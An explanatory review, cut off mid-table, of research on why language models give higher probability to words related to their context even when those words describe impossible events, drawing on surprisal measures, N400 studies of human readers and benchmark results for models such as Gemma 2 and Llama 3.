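# Why large language models predict words related to their context even when those words do not fit

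## What the bias is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It tends to give a higher probability to words related to that text in meaning or topic, sometimes even when they make the sentence nonsensical. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". The first is impossible because a brake cannot give out a ticket, while the second is only unlikely. The models in the study, all of them open ones such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least half of such pairs.

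Unlike "explorer", "brake" has to do with cars. Semantic relatedness is this closeness between a word and its context, whether or not the word fits the sentence. Relatedness bias is a model's tendency to give a word too much probability because the word is related to the context.

### From next words to whole sentences

Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. The probabilities at each position always add up to one, so raising the probability of "brake" lowers the total probability of the other words. A model with only this training is called a base model. Chatbots use instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained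 further to follow instructions and answer users.

The probability of a sentence follows by multiplication: the probability of the first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, derives this from the chain rule of probability:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

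Products of many small numbers are awkward to read, so researchers mostly work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

If the words in "The brake failed" had probabilities of 1/8, 1/512 and 1/64 (invented numbers), their surprisals would be 3, 9 and 6 bits. These add up to 18 bits, so the probability of the sentence would be 1 in 2^18, or about 1 in 262,000. Each extra bit halves the probability. Models work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but the same arithmetic applies. *Modeling structure-building in the brain with CCG parsing and large language models* (2022), which uses DeepMind's model Chinchilla, calculates the surprisal of a word by adding up the surprisals of its tokens.

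Language models give every sentence a probability above zero, so a zero probability cannot be used to identify ungrammatical sentences. A fixed cut-off does not help much either, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons other than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical. In GPT-2, an early and small model, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" even has a lower surprisal than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Researchers usually deal with this by using minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one controlled respect and are compared only with each other.

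The two parking-ticket sentences are identical up to the last word, called the critical word. The earlier words contribute the same factors to both products, so the comparison depends only on the probability of the critical word times the probability of the full stop after it. The full stop is included because "by the brake" could otherwise be the start of a sensible phrase, such as "by the brake inspector", and a high probability for "brake" would not be a mistake. A model scores a point when it gives the possible sentence a higher probability, however small the difference, and random guessing would score 50%.

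These pairs are less closely matched than the ones grammarians use. Hu and colleagues define a good grammatical pair as two sentences that express practically the same message and differ only in grammar. Here the word itself changes, and its frequency and length change with it. The English sentences come from *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension* (Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland, 2021), a study of human readers that limited this problem by reusing words. Its critical words include 137 nouns for people and 137 for inanimate things, each used once as the related word in one sentence and once as the unrelated word in another. Frequency is therefore roughly balanced across the set, though not within any single pair, and Michaelov and colleagues found that it affected the models' scores.

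Another method is to ask a model which of the two events is possible. Hu and colleagues object to this approach for grammar, because answering takes more than the knowledge being tested. A model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training could have learned the grammar perfectly and still fail the question. Michaelov and colleagues also measured probabilities, and they used only base models because they wanted to know how much knowledge of the world affects prediction, which is a separate matter from whether a model can answer questions about that knowledge.

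### Related, typical and possible

Relatedness is easy to confuse with event typicality and possibility, which usually accompany it. Event typicality is how usual the described event is in the world, and possibility is whether the event, taken literally, could happen at all. One of the sentences by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...", has five endings that distinguish the three properties.

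| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related | Relatedness score, average for the type | Plausibility rating (1–7), average for the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes | 0.23 | 6.7 |
| patient | yes | no | yes | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| guest | yes | no | no | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| medication | no | no | yes | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| stamp | no | no | no | 0.04 | 1.0 |

(The numbers are averages over all 155 sentences of the set, so they describe words of the "patient" type, say, and not "patient" itself.)

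A patient or a guest could discover a cure, though it would be unusual, but a medication or a stamp could not, because only living beings can discover things. Linguists call this an animacy violation. Patients and medications are related to diseases, while guests and stamps are not. The impossible sentences here all contain animacy violations, though sentences can describe impossible events in many other ways.

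*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) studied the line between the unusual and the impossible with phrases like "baking a cake inside an oven", which is probable. Replacing the oven with an airfryer makes the phrase improbable, and replacing it with a freezer makes it impossible. Replacing it with a sigh makes it what the paper calls inconceivable, because no change in the laws of nature would make it possible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) has a similar contrast. Craving tears is odd, but one can drink them, while one cannot drink a laptop. By the stricter vocabulary of *Shades of Zero*, a stamp that discovers a cure is also inconceivable, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) labels the sentences of this set that way. Michaelov and colleagues call them impossible, and "impossible"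 has that wider sense below.

Typicality ratings do not fully capture whether an event is possible, at least on the scales researchers use. The 149 participants in the cake experiment consistently sorted the phrases into the four groups. But when people rated how likely the events were, from 0 to 100, the impossible and inconceivable events both scored near zero, and the ratings did not distinguish them. The ratings in the table are also close together at the low end, where words of the "guest" type average 1.7 and words of the "medication" type 1.3, based on only six native speakers. On that scale, a model that prefers "medication" to "guest" has made a small mistake, even though it has preferred something that cannot happen to something that can.

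### Putting a number on relatedness

Most measures of relatedness start from an idea that Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trace to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954: a word's meaning shows in the company it keeps. A program goes through a large body of text and gives every word a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that words with similar surroundings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as the score:

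$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If each word's vector had two numbers instead of the usual hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, would have a cosine of 0. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compare a word with a whole context by averaging the vectors of all the context words and taking the cosine between that average and the critical word's vector. They use ready-made vectors from a system called fastText.

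The scores in the table come from an older method, latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each of many documents and compresses the counts into a vector for each word. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues scored the critical word against each content word before it and averaged the results. They also required that, for each sentence, no unrelated word score higher than a related one. Porada describes a still simpler measure, pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. "Drink" and "coffee" score high on this measure. If "coffee" turned up as the object of "drink" eight times as often as chance predicts, the score would be 3 bits.

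These measures only approximate relatedness. In the fastText study, relatedness scores from vectors trained on web pages correlated with the log frequency of the words at 0.67 to 0.69, while scores from vectors trained on Wikipedia correlated at only 0.34 to 0.35. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that rare words get poorer vectors and so look less related than they are. Unless an analysis controls for frequency, a preference for related words measured with the web-trained vectors may partly be a preference for common words.

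Human judgments avoid some of this, since researchers can ask people directly how strongly two words are related. The raters of the cure sentences instead judged how plausible each ending was, and their answers varied with relatedness. They gave words like "patient" 2.3 and words like "guest" 1.7, although a verb like "discover" accepts both. A plausibility rating is therefore a poor substitute for a relatedness rating, even if the two often agree.

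Relatedness is also broader than similarity. Two words can be related because the things they name share many features, like a knife and a spoon, or because those things belong to the same scene, like a jacket and a snowman in a story about children playing outside after a blizzard. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues cite experiments with both kinds of word in which readers processed the related word more easily than an unrelated one, even where the related word made no sense. Words can also be related as part and whole ("brake" and "car") or as opposites ("hot" and "cold"). A single cosine does not distinguish between these relations. Cao and colleagues separate learning that two words are related from learning how they are related, and the cure sentences require the second. "Doctor" and "medication" are both close to "cure" and "disease", but they can play different parts in a discovery.

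### What counts as inappropriate

Saying that a model gives "brake" too much probability requires a standard for the right amount. There are at least three such standards, and they can give different results.

In the parking-ticket sentences, a model should assign a higher probability to an ending that describes something that can happen in the world than to one that describes something that cannot.

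One could instead judge a model against text. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities that words have in text, so by this standard it errs only when it gives a word more probability than the word has there. How often text mentions an event can differ from how often the event happens. Porada notes that "a person dying" appears in writing more often than "a person breathing", because hardly anyone writes that somebody is breathing. A model that reproduces this difference makes no error by this standard. Michaelov and colleagues report an error by roughly this standard in models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models gave common words more probability than the words' 5-gram probability, which is the probability of a word given the four words before it, estimated from counts.

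The text standard is much harder to apply to relatedness. Hardly anyone has written either of the parking-ticket sentences, so there is nothing to count. Counting shorter sequences doesn't solve the problem, because a 5-gram includes only the four preceding words. A word made likely by the topic of the whole sentence would seem over-predicted even if the model had its probability exactly right.

Under the remaining standard, a word is inappropriate if it does not serve the purpose of the user's request. Research on semantic leakage relies on a similar standard. Semantic leakage occurs when an irrelevant concept in the prompt unduly influences the meaning of the generated text.

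Suppose a user asks for a children's story in which a stamp discovers the cure for a disease. When the story names the discoverer, "stamp" is the word the user wanted, even though the event is impossible. Now suppose another user mentions that her brother works on a fishing boat and asks for a vegetarian dinner for him, and the model suggests salmon. People eat salmon every day, and in ordinary text a fishing boat may well make "salmon" more likely, but the suggestion is wrong because salmon isn't vegetarian.

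### Why the test sentences set the cues against each other

Relatedness is usually a good guide to the next word. Coherent text stays on its topic, so a word related to what came before is more likely to come next, and Michaelov and colleagues call the tendency to predict related words adaptive in principle for this reason. This also makes the bias hard to see. A program with no information about doctors or stamps that simply picked the ending with the higher relatedness score would do very well at choosing "doctor" over "stamp", since words of those types average 0.23 and 0.04. Anyone who looked only at that comparison might mistake its success for knowledge of who discovers cures.

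Making the two words equally related to the context does not expose the bias either. Michaelov and colleagues discuss an item published in 2000 by the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson, in which a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with leaves, which would work as a pillow, or with water, which would not. Glenberg and Robertson balanced how related the two words were to the story, so relatedness could not help a reader or a model find the right answer, or mislead them much.

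The crude program would have to guess between "guest" and "stamp", which both score 0.04, and would almost always wrongly choose "medication", at 0.19, over "guest". Both comparisons use the same possible word and require knowing that lifeless things cannot discover anything. If a language model does worse on the comparison with "medication", general ignorance of what can discover a cure would not fully explain the drop, and the word's relatedness to the context becomes the likely explanation. The comparisons are not perfectly matched, since human raters also found the related impossible words slightly less absurd than the unrelated ones, at 1.3 against 1.0.

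## Related but wrong words in human reading and in early language models

Psychologists studied how related words affect human readers long before anyone measured the effect in language models. Much of their evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage dips, a response called the N400. *Category Mistakes Electrified* explains that most words produce an N400, but that it is larger when the word was hard to anticipate or process. Kutas and Hillyard first described the N400 using sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks", in which "socks" produced a larger N400 than "butter" did.

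A word can make sense in its sentence and still produce a large N400. Naumann and Petersen (2021), in *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400*, give the example "Don't touch the wet dog", where "dog" produces a larger N400 than "paint" would. Readers expect "dog" less than "paint". Researchers usually measure how expected a word is by its cloze probability, the share of people who supply that word when asked to continue the text. In some studies, the correlation between cloze probability and the N400 is 0.8 or higher. But two words that hardly anyone supplies can produce N400s of different sizes, and relatedness is one reason.

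### How readers respond to related words that do not fit

Federmeier and Kutas (1999), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, had people read pairs of sentences that led them to expect a particular last word. In one pair, the owners want their hotel to look like a tropical resort, so along the driveway they plant rows of "palms", "pines" or "tulips". Readers expect "palms". The other two words have the same low cloze probability, but "pines" produced a smaller N400 than "tulips".

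Federmeier and Kutas explained this by the features that the context brings to mind. A reader who expects "palms" is already thinking of something tall that grows in the tropics. Pines don't grow in the tropics, but they are tall and they are trees, so the reader has some of their features in mind before reading the word. Tulips are neither tall nor trees. Both endings are unexpected but possible, since a hotel could plant either.

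In *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Language Comprehension*, Metusalem, Kutas and colleagues (2010) wrote 72 three-sentence stories about common events, with some versions containing a word that makes no sense in its sentence. In one story, a visitor gets into a special exhibit at an art museum "after waiting in a long" line, and other versions replace "line" with "painting", which is related to the museum but doesn't fit, or "toothbrush", which is unrelated and doesn't fit either.

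The related words came from 45 students, who pictured each scene and listed people and things likely to be there. For each scene, the experimenters took the highest-scoring item that none of 30 other students had supplied as the next word. They shuffled these words among the stories to get the unrelated ones, so both groups contained the same nouns and had the same word lengths and frequencies. Within each story they matched the two words for animacy, so if the related word was a lifeless thing where the sentence needed a living one, the unrelated word was too.

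Thirty students read the stories, with the last sentence appearing one word at a time. The expected words produced the smallest N400, the unrelated words the largest, and the related words one in between. Related words that didn't fit were therefore easier to process than unrelated ones, but still much harder than the expected words. Calculated from the test statistics, the gap was about 0.66 standard deviations between related and unrelated words (F = 13.00) and about 1.09 between expected and related words (F = 35.44).

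The full journal article of 2012, *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Sentence Comprehension*, reports that the effect held after controlling for associations between single words, such as "museum" and "exhibit" priming "painting" whatever the story was about. (Priming is the effect by which an earlier word makes a related later word easier to process or more probable.) These associations were a possible explanation because the related words had slightly higher relatedness scores by latent semantic analysis, at 0.268 against 0.220. Metusalem and colleagues replied that words for things from the same event naturally occur together in text, which makes word associations hard to separate from knowledge of the event. In a second experiment, people read the last sentences without the stories before them, and the effect disappeared. So the advantage of "painting" depends on the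 reader knowing about the museum visit.

The N400, though an early response, is also sensitive to impossibility to some extent. Naumann and Petersen discuss an experiment that compared sentences such as "they cautioned the trainees" with impossible ones such as "they cautioned the drawer". The experimenters matched the two nouns for cloze probability and for relatedness to the context, and "drawer" still produced a slightly larger N400.

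### Priming and distraction in BERT and its contemporaries

Some of the first tests on language models borrowed the idea of priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues Using Tests from Semantic Priming*, tested BERT, a Google model that learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. They took pairs of English words that show priming in people and put either the related word or an unrelated one into the context of a blank. BERT also showed priming; for instance, "airplane" raised the probability of "pilot". The effect shrank as the rest of the sentence gave more information about the missing word, and in the most informative sentences a related word could even lower the missing word's probability.

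Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used primes that pointed to a wrong answer. BERT tended to complete "Birds can ..." with "talk" when "Talk?" came before it. This is weak evidence of relatedness bias because the wrong answer is the prime itself. The effect could come entirely from contextual entrainment, the rise in a word's probability because that same word appeared earlier.

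Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, built a test that helps separate the two effects. In a typical item, Sebastian lives in France and the model must name the capital of his country. Without distractions, all the models gave "Paris" a higher probability than any other capital in the set. They then inserted up to three irrelevant facts. Some were related to the question, such as Rowan living in Indonesia, and others were not, such as Rowan driving a car.

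They tested eight models: two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa (a similar model trained on more text) and four of GPT-2, ranging from 110 million to 1.56 billion parameters. They used 25,792 items to test related distractors and 15,136 to test unrelated ones. A single related distractor made the models prefer the right answer substantially less often. Adding a second and third had little further effect, and a couple of models recovered somewhat. With unrelated distractors, accuracy stayed very high and fell only gradually, although each one made the right answer a little less probable.

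Some of the related distractors named a capital, such as Jakarta, and others named only a country. Both kinds misled the models about as much. If only the capitals had misled them, contextual entrainment would be the obvious explanation, because the wrong answer was already in the text. But a model that answers "Jakarta" after reading "Indonesia" has produced a related word that it had not just seen.

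The order of the facts also mattered. When the question was about the person mentioned last, accuracy declined steadily instead of dropping sharply in every model except the smallest GPT-2. Distance from the blank cannot fully explain this, because distractors placed between a person and that person's country also caused the sharp drop, even though the country was then closer to the blank. Pandia and Ettinger suspect that models link a person mainly to whatever comes after the name.

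They concluded that superficial cues largely drive the predictions. Their items support this for simple facts, but the evidence is less varied than the large number of items makes it seem, because all of them are variations on 22 facts about countries, professions, monuments and sports. The larger version of RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, was the most robust model, and larger models were mostly more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

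### The same sentences given to people and models

Psychologists disagree about why related but wrong words are easier to process than unrelated ones. DeLong and Kutas call the effect collateral facilitation and treat it as a by-product of prediction. A reader who anticipates one word activates its features, which makes other words with those features easier to process. Other researchers think a separate associative mechanism is needed to explain the effect, and it does seem wasteful for an efficient predictor to prepare for words that don't make sense in context.

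*Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2022) uses language models to test part of this dispute. Language models are trained only to predict words. If they also assign "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush", then prediction is enough to produce the effect, even if the brain produces it in another way.

Michaelov and Bergen used the sentences from three human experiments. One set was the stories by Metusalem and colleagues. In the other two sets, by Ito and colleagues (2016) and DeLong and colleagues (2019), one wrong word is related to the word readers expect and another is unrelated. For example, Meg goes to the park to walk her "dog" (expected), "tail" (related) or "tyre" (unrelated), and a commuter drives to work in her "car", "brakes" or "poetry". In all three experiments, the related word had produced a smaller N400 than the unrelated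 one.

Four of the eight models were masked models, which learn to fill in blanks as BERT does, and four were next-word models, the largest of which had 7.5 billion parameters. Michaelov and Bergen gave each model only the text before the critical word and compared the surprisal of the related and the unrelated word. The table gives the F statistic for each comparison, which is higher when the difference between the two groups of words is larger relative to the remaining variation.

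| Model | Type | Ito and colleagues' sentences | DeLong and colleagues' sentences | Metusalem and colleagues' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked | 7.15 | below 0.1 | 77.1 |
| ALBERT | masked | 20.6 | 6.3 | 78.7 |
| RoBERTa | masked | 60.8 | 50.7 | 188.1 |
| XLM-R | masked | 21.2 | 18.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-2 | next-word | 64.0 | 120.7 | 211.5 |
| GPT-Neo | next-word | 64.1 | 111.7 | 200.1 |
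| GPT-J | next-word | 62.5 | 132.6 | 265.5 |
| XGLM | next-word | 72.6 | 122.4 | 222.5 |

In 23 of the 24 comparisons, the related word had significantly lower surprisal after correction for the number of tests. The exception was BERT on the sentences by DeLong and colleagues, where there was almost no difference (p = 0.93). The effect appeared in both the English-only models and the multilingual ones, XLM-R and XGLM. F statistics do not measure how many bits of surprisal separate the words, but the results are very consistent evidence that the effect exists.

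Michaelov and Bergen point out that BERT was the least powerful model they tested, and suggest that better models are more likely to show human-like patterns. However, in every column of the table, all four masked models have lower values than all four next-word models. Masked models learn to use the text on both sides of a blank, but here they had text on only one side. This unfamiliar task may have weakened their results as much as any lack of quality did.

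Some related words may also have scored higher than unrelated ones partly because they could begin a phrase that fits. In another of the stories, a mountain biker who has hit a tree was lucky to be wearing his "helmet", "dirt" or "table". Michaelov and Bergen did not score what follows the critical word, so "dirt" may have gained from phrases like "dirt-bike helmet", as "brake" could from "brake inspector". This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since few of the quoted examples could continue this way.

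More importantly, "painting" and "toothbrush" are both wrong. The experiment therefore shows that relatedness raises the probability of words that don't fit, but it doesn't show whether the increase is ever large enough to make such a word more probable than an unrelated word that does fit.

### Fast anticipation and considered judgement

The N400 is over within about half a second, and people who have time to think respond to these sentences quite differently. Metusalem and colleagues used only related words that nobody had supplied as a continuation. Raters of the cure sentences scored endings like "medication" close to the bottom of the plausibility scale. The students in the EEG experiment also understood what they read, since all but one answered at least 90% of the comprehension questions correctly and the other answered 88.9%.

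The brain's later responses also differ from the N400. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, describe a series of later positive waves that researchers associate with fitting the word into the sentence, or with detecting and correcting an anomaly. Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*, give a well-known example of what psychologists call a semantic illusion, "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam". Eggs, breakfast and eating are so closely related that "eat" does not produce the N400 expected in such an odd sentence. It does produce a later positive wave, the P600, so the problem shows up only in the reader's slower response.

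Researchers compute surprisal from a language model's next-word probabilities, and a program that writes text with the model picks its words from the same probabilities. A reader whose brain finds "painting" easier to process because it is related to the context still doesn't say it, whereas a model that gives the word a higher probability becomes more likely to write it. The effect may be tiny, however. If relatedness lowered a word's surprisal from 20 bits to 15 (invented numbers), the word would become 32 times as probable but would still turn up only about once in 33,000 tries.

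Michaelov and Bergen draw a similar distinction. They think models' predictions resemble the N400 more than they resemble cloze answers, and note that comprehension involves much more than the kind of prediction behind the N400. A model that matches the N400 therefore matches one early stage of human reading, which does not show whether the model understands the text. The match also does not settle the dispute among psychologists, because the brain could also use a separate associative mechanism even if prediction alone can produce the effect in a model.

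### Natural texts and reading times

If prediction explains the human effect, relatedness should explain little about ordinary reading once a model's word probabilities are taken into account. Østergaard and colleagues tested this with EEG recordings and reading times from 56 people who read Dutch texts of about 600 words each at their own pace. They measured how related each content word was to its context in ten ways, varying the system that supplied the vectors and the amount of preceding text. They then tested whether each measure helped to predict the N400 or the reading time beyond what the word's probability, averaged over four GPT models, already predicted.

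In 18 of the 20 analyses, the evidence favoured no effect of a word's relatedness to the text. The other two gave only anecdotal evidence of an effect, meaning that the data were at most three times as likely with an effect as without one. One of them found the usual smaller N400 for related words. The other found the opposite of the usual effect, with people reading words more slowly when they were more related to the text. Østergaard and colleagues describe these results as reliable, which seems too strong for two weak results out of twenty.

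The outcome fits Michaelov and Bergen's account but does not test it strongly. Writers of ordinary texts seldom use a related word that doesn't fit, so related words are usually also probable ones, and a statistical analysis can't easily separate the effects of relatedness and probability. The choice of vectors also mattered. With averaged word vectors, the estimated effect on the N400 changed direction, though there was no evidence that the reversed effect was real. Østergaard and colleagues also mention work by Salicchi and Hsu (2025), in which relatedness did not help explain the N400 beyond surprisal but did help explain the P600.

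Relatedness may affect reading times less than it affects the N400. In an eye-tracking experiment from 2000 that puzzled Metusalem and colleagues, people read the odd sentence "The lumberjack chopped the axe early in the morning". They looked at "axe" for just as long when the sentence was about a young man instead, although axes have much more to do with lumberjacks.

Michaelov and Levy offer a possible reason. Readers usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds. By their estimate, the brain starts preparing to move the eyes off a word at most 450 milliseconds after they landed on the word before it, while the N400 to that earlier word is still under way. The reader cannot yet fully understand the sentence, so predictions based on the last word or two may matter most.

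To test this, they used eye-tracking data from 470 people reading short passages and 14 people reading a novel. They compared these data with three families of language models, of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. For each saved version, they calculated how closely its surprisals followed those from two-word sequences and the time people spent on a word before first leaving it. Versions that followed the two-word surprisals more closely also followed the reading times more closely, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 in every family and both datasets. In the Pythia family, the fit to reading times peaked after about 2 billion words and word pieces of training text, out of 300 billion, and then declined. Michaelov and Bergen (2026) later reported the opposite trend for the N400 in *Better language models better model the N400, but not reading time*.

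At their best, the language models still matched reading times slightly better than raw counts of word sequences did. Michaelov and Levy suggest two possible explanations, which their data do not distinguish. The models may simply estimate the probabilities of rare sequences better, or weaker models may also capture how related individual words are, and readers' eyes may respond to this.

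## Tests that set relatedness against possibility

Michaelov and Bergen compared wrong words only with each other. It would be a more serious mistake for a model to give a higher probability to a related word that doesn't fit than to an unrelated word that does. Before 2025 there was little reason to expect this mistake, because language models had done well on tests with impossible events.

### Why the earlier results looked good

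Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, made impossible sentences by swapping the two nouns in possible ones, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher". They tested five models, from BERT to MPT, a next-word model with 30 billion parameters. On 128 such pairs, the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability 93% to 98% of the time. The models did worse on 129 pairs in which both nouns were people and the swapped sentence was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". They scored between 74% and 84% on these, while people rated the likelier sentence more plausible in 95% of pairs.

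Swapping the nouns keeps the words the same, so a model can't prefer one sentence because of word frequency or topic. But the possible sentence in each pair also describes a typical event, such as a teacher buying a laptop. A model could therefore succeed by tracking which events are typical, without distinguishing unusual events from impossible ones. A much simpler program that scores how closely each noun matches the usual participants in an event got 90% of these pairs right.

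Relatedness was also a problem in another of their sets, which compared "The actor won the award" with "The actor won the battle". Awards are both more typical for actors and more closely associated with them. Michaelov and colleagues point out that in other studies of impossible events, with sentences like "the peanut was in love", the best answer was also always a typical event.

Two studies compared impossible events with unusual ones. Kauf and colleagues found that impossible sentences had lower probabilities on average than unlikely ones, though the gap was only about a third as large as in people's ratings. However, they compared sentences on different subjects, such as one about a laptop and one about a nanny. Jones and colleagues (2022) used Glenberg and Robertson's stories, such as the one about the camper's pillow. According to Michaelov and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa did not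 consistently give the possible ending a higher probability than the impossible one. GPT-3, a much larger model, did so on average, but Jones and colleagues did not report the share of stories in which it did. The stories also balance relatedness, which hides the bias.

### Results for the five kinds of ending

Michaelov and colleagues put relatedness and possibility in conflict by giving each sentence five endings. In the sentence about the cure for a disease, "doctor" is typical, "patient" and "guest" are unusual, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible. Only "guest" and "stamp" are unrelated to the context. Each comparison pairs two of these kinds of ending in every sentence. A model's score is the share of pairs it gets right.

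The paper's text gives 35 base models and 154 English pairs per comparison, but its tables list 40 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and scores that correspond to 155 pairs. The table below shows the scores of four of these models and the average over all 40.

| Better ending | Worse ending | Average of 40 models | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral NeMo | BLOOM 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
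| doctor | stamp | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| doctor | medication | 93.0% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| doctor | guest | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| doctor | patient | 82.7% | 86.5% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 76.8% |
| patient | stamp | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| patient | medication | 74.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| guest | stamp | 77.7% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
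| guest | medication | 32.4% | 16.8% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 42.6% |

In the first experiment, which covers the comparisons with "doctor", the models did very well on "doctor" against "stamp", a comparison that resembles the earlier tests. Replacing "stamp" with the related word "medication" lowered the average by about six points, so relatedness caused some errors even when the right answer was typical. As in the study by Kauf and colleagues, the models were worse at separating a typical event from an unusual one than from an impossible one. They scored lower on "doctor" against "patient" than against "medication", and lower against "guest" than against "stamp".

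In the second experiment, the possible event was unusual, and relatedness made a much larger difference. Replacing "stamp" with "medication" lowered average accuracy by about 21 points when the possible ending was "patient" and by 45 points when it was "guest". With "guest", the average fell far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The averages rank the endings in the order doctor, patient, medication, guest, stamp. All the related words come before the unrelated ones, and within each group the possible words come before the impossible one. So the models did respond to possibility, or to something that usually accompanies it, but relatedness had the stronger effect in these sentences. Michaelov and colleagues go further and suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness instead of knowledge of the world.

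### Worse than guessing

Gemma 2 9B was right on only 26 of the 155 pairs that set words like "guest" against words like "medication". Someone tossing a coin for each pair would get between 65 and 90 right about 96% of the time. In English, 38 of the 40 models got fewer than 65 right, one got 65, and BLOOM 1.7B did best with 66.

Missing information alone cannot explain scores this low. A model with no information about what can discover a cure, and no other bias toward either word, would be right about half the time. Gemma was wrong in 129 of 155 pairs, so something must have regularly biased it toward the impossible word.

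Gemma ranked the possible word higher in 116 of the pairs that set it against an unrelated impossible word, such as "guest" against "stamp". It did so in only 26 of the pairs that used the same sentences and possible words but a related impossible word, such as "medication". In at least 90 sentences, therefore, Gemma had enough information to favour the possible word over the unrelated impossible one, but still ranked the related impossible one above both.

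The scores don't measure how large the difference in probability is, and both words may be very unlikely. Gemma gave "doctor" a higher probability than "medication" in 93.5% of pairs, so the result doesn't mean it would usually write about medications discovering cures. The result matters more when the true or intended event is unusual. Michaelov and colleagues argue that any practical use of these models is likely to involve such events, and they mention medicine as a field where mistakes would be serious.

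### The same comparison in Mandarin

The Mandarin sentences come from a study of human readers by Chow and Phillips (2013). In the versions of one sentence, a star student "solved" a maths problem (typical), "hung" it (possible but unusual and unrelated), "baffled" it (impossible but related) or "restrained" it (impossible and unrelated). Michaelov and colleagues used only models reported to have Mandarin in their training text, and their table lists 25. They report 57 pairs, but the scores correspond to 58.

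On average, the models scored 92% on words like "solved" against words like "restrained", and 81% when the impossible word was related, like "baffled". When the possible word was unrelated and the impossible one was related, as with "hung" against "baffled", the average fell to 34%. Scores on this last test ranged from 22% for BLOOM 1.7B, which had done best in English, to exactly 50% for Yi 1.5 6B. As in English, no model did better than chance.

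On "hung" against "restrained", where neither word is related, the average was only 55% in Mandarin, compared with 78% in English. This is an important difference, although Michaelov and colleagues call the patterns in the two languages almost identical. In Mandarin, the models hardly separated possible from impossible events even without a related word present. The Mandarin scores still show a pull towards "baffled", but they are weaker evidence that this pull overrides a distinction the models can otherwise make. "Baffled" would also fit if the roles were reversed, since maths problems baffle students. Some of the errors may therefore come from confusing who did what to whom, and not just from a shared topic.

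### Separating relatedness from typicality and frequency

Words vary even within each of the five kinds of ending. One "guest" may be more closely related to its sentence than another, or may be a more common word. In a third experiment, Michaelov and colleagues applied a regression to the English pairs, for which they had relatedness scores and plausibility ratings. This statistical method estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant.

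The regression predicts whether a model gets a pair right from six numbers: the relatedness (R), typicality (T) and frequency (F) of the possible word (p) and of the impossible word (i). In simplified form:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_p + \beta_2 R_i + \beta_3 T_p + \beta_4 T_i + \beta_5 F_p + \beta_6 F_i$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If greater relatedness of the possible word added 0.7 to it (an invented number), the odds would roughly double. Odds of 1:1, for example, would become about 2:1, raising the chance of a right answer from 50% to about 67%. The full regression also lets the starting level and the effect of each property vary by model and by sentence.

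To test a property, they fitted the regression with and without it. The χ² value is twice the difference between the two versions' log-likelihoods, so a higher value means that the regression describes the answers worse without that property. For a single property, a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Property | χ² for the possible word | χ² for the impossible word |
|---|---|---|
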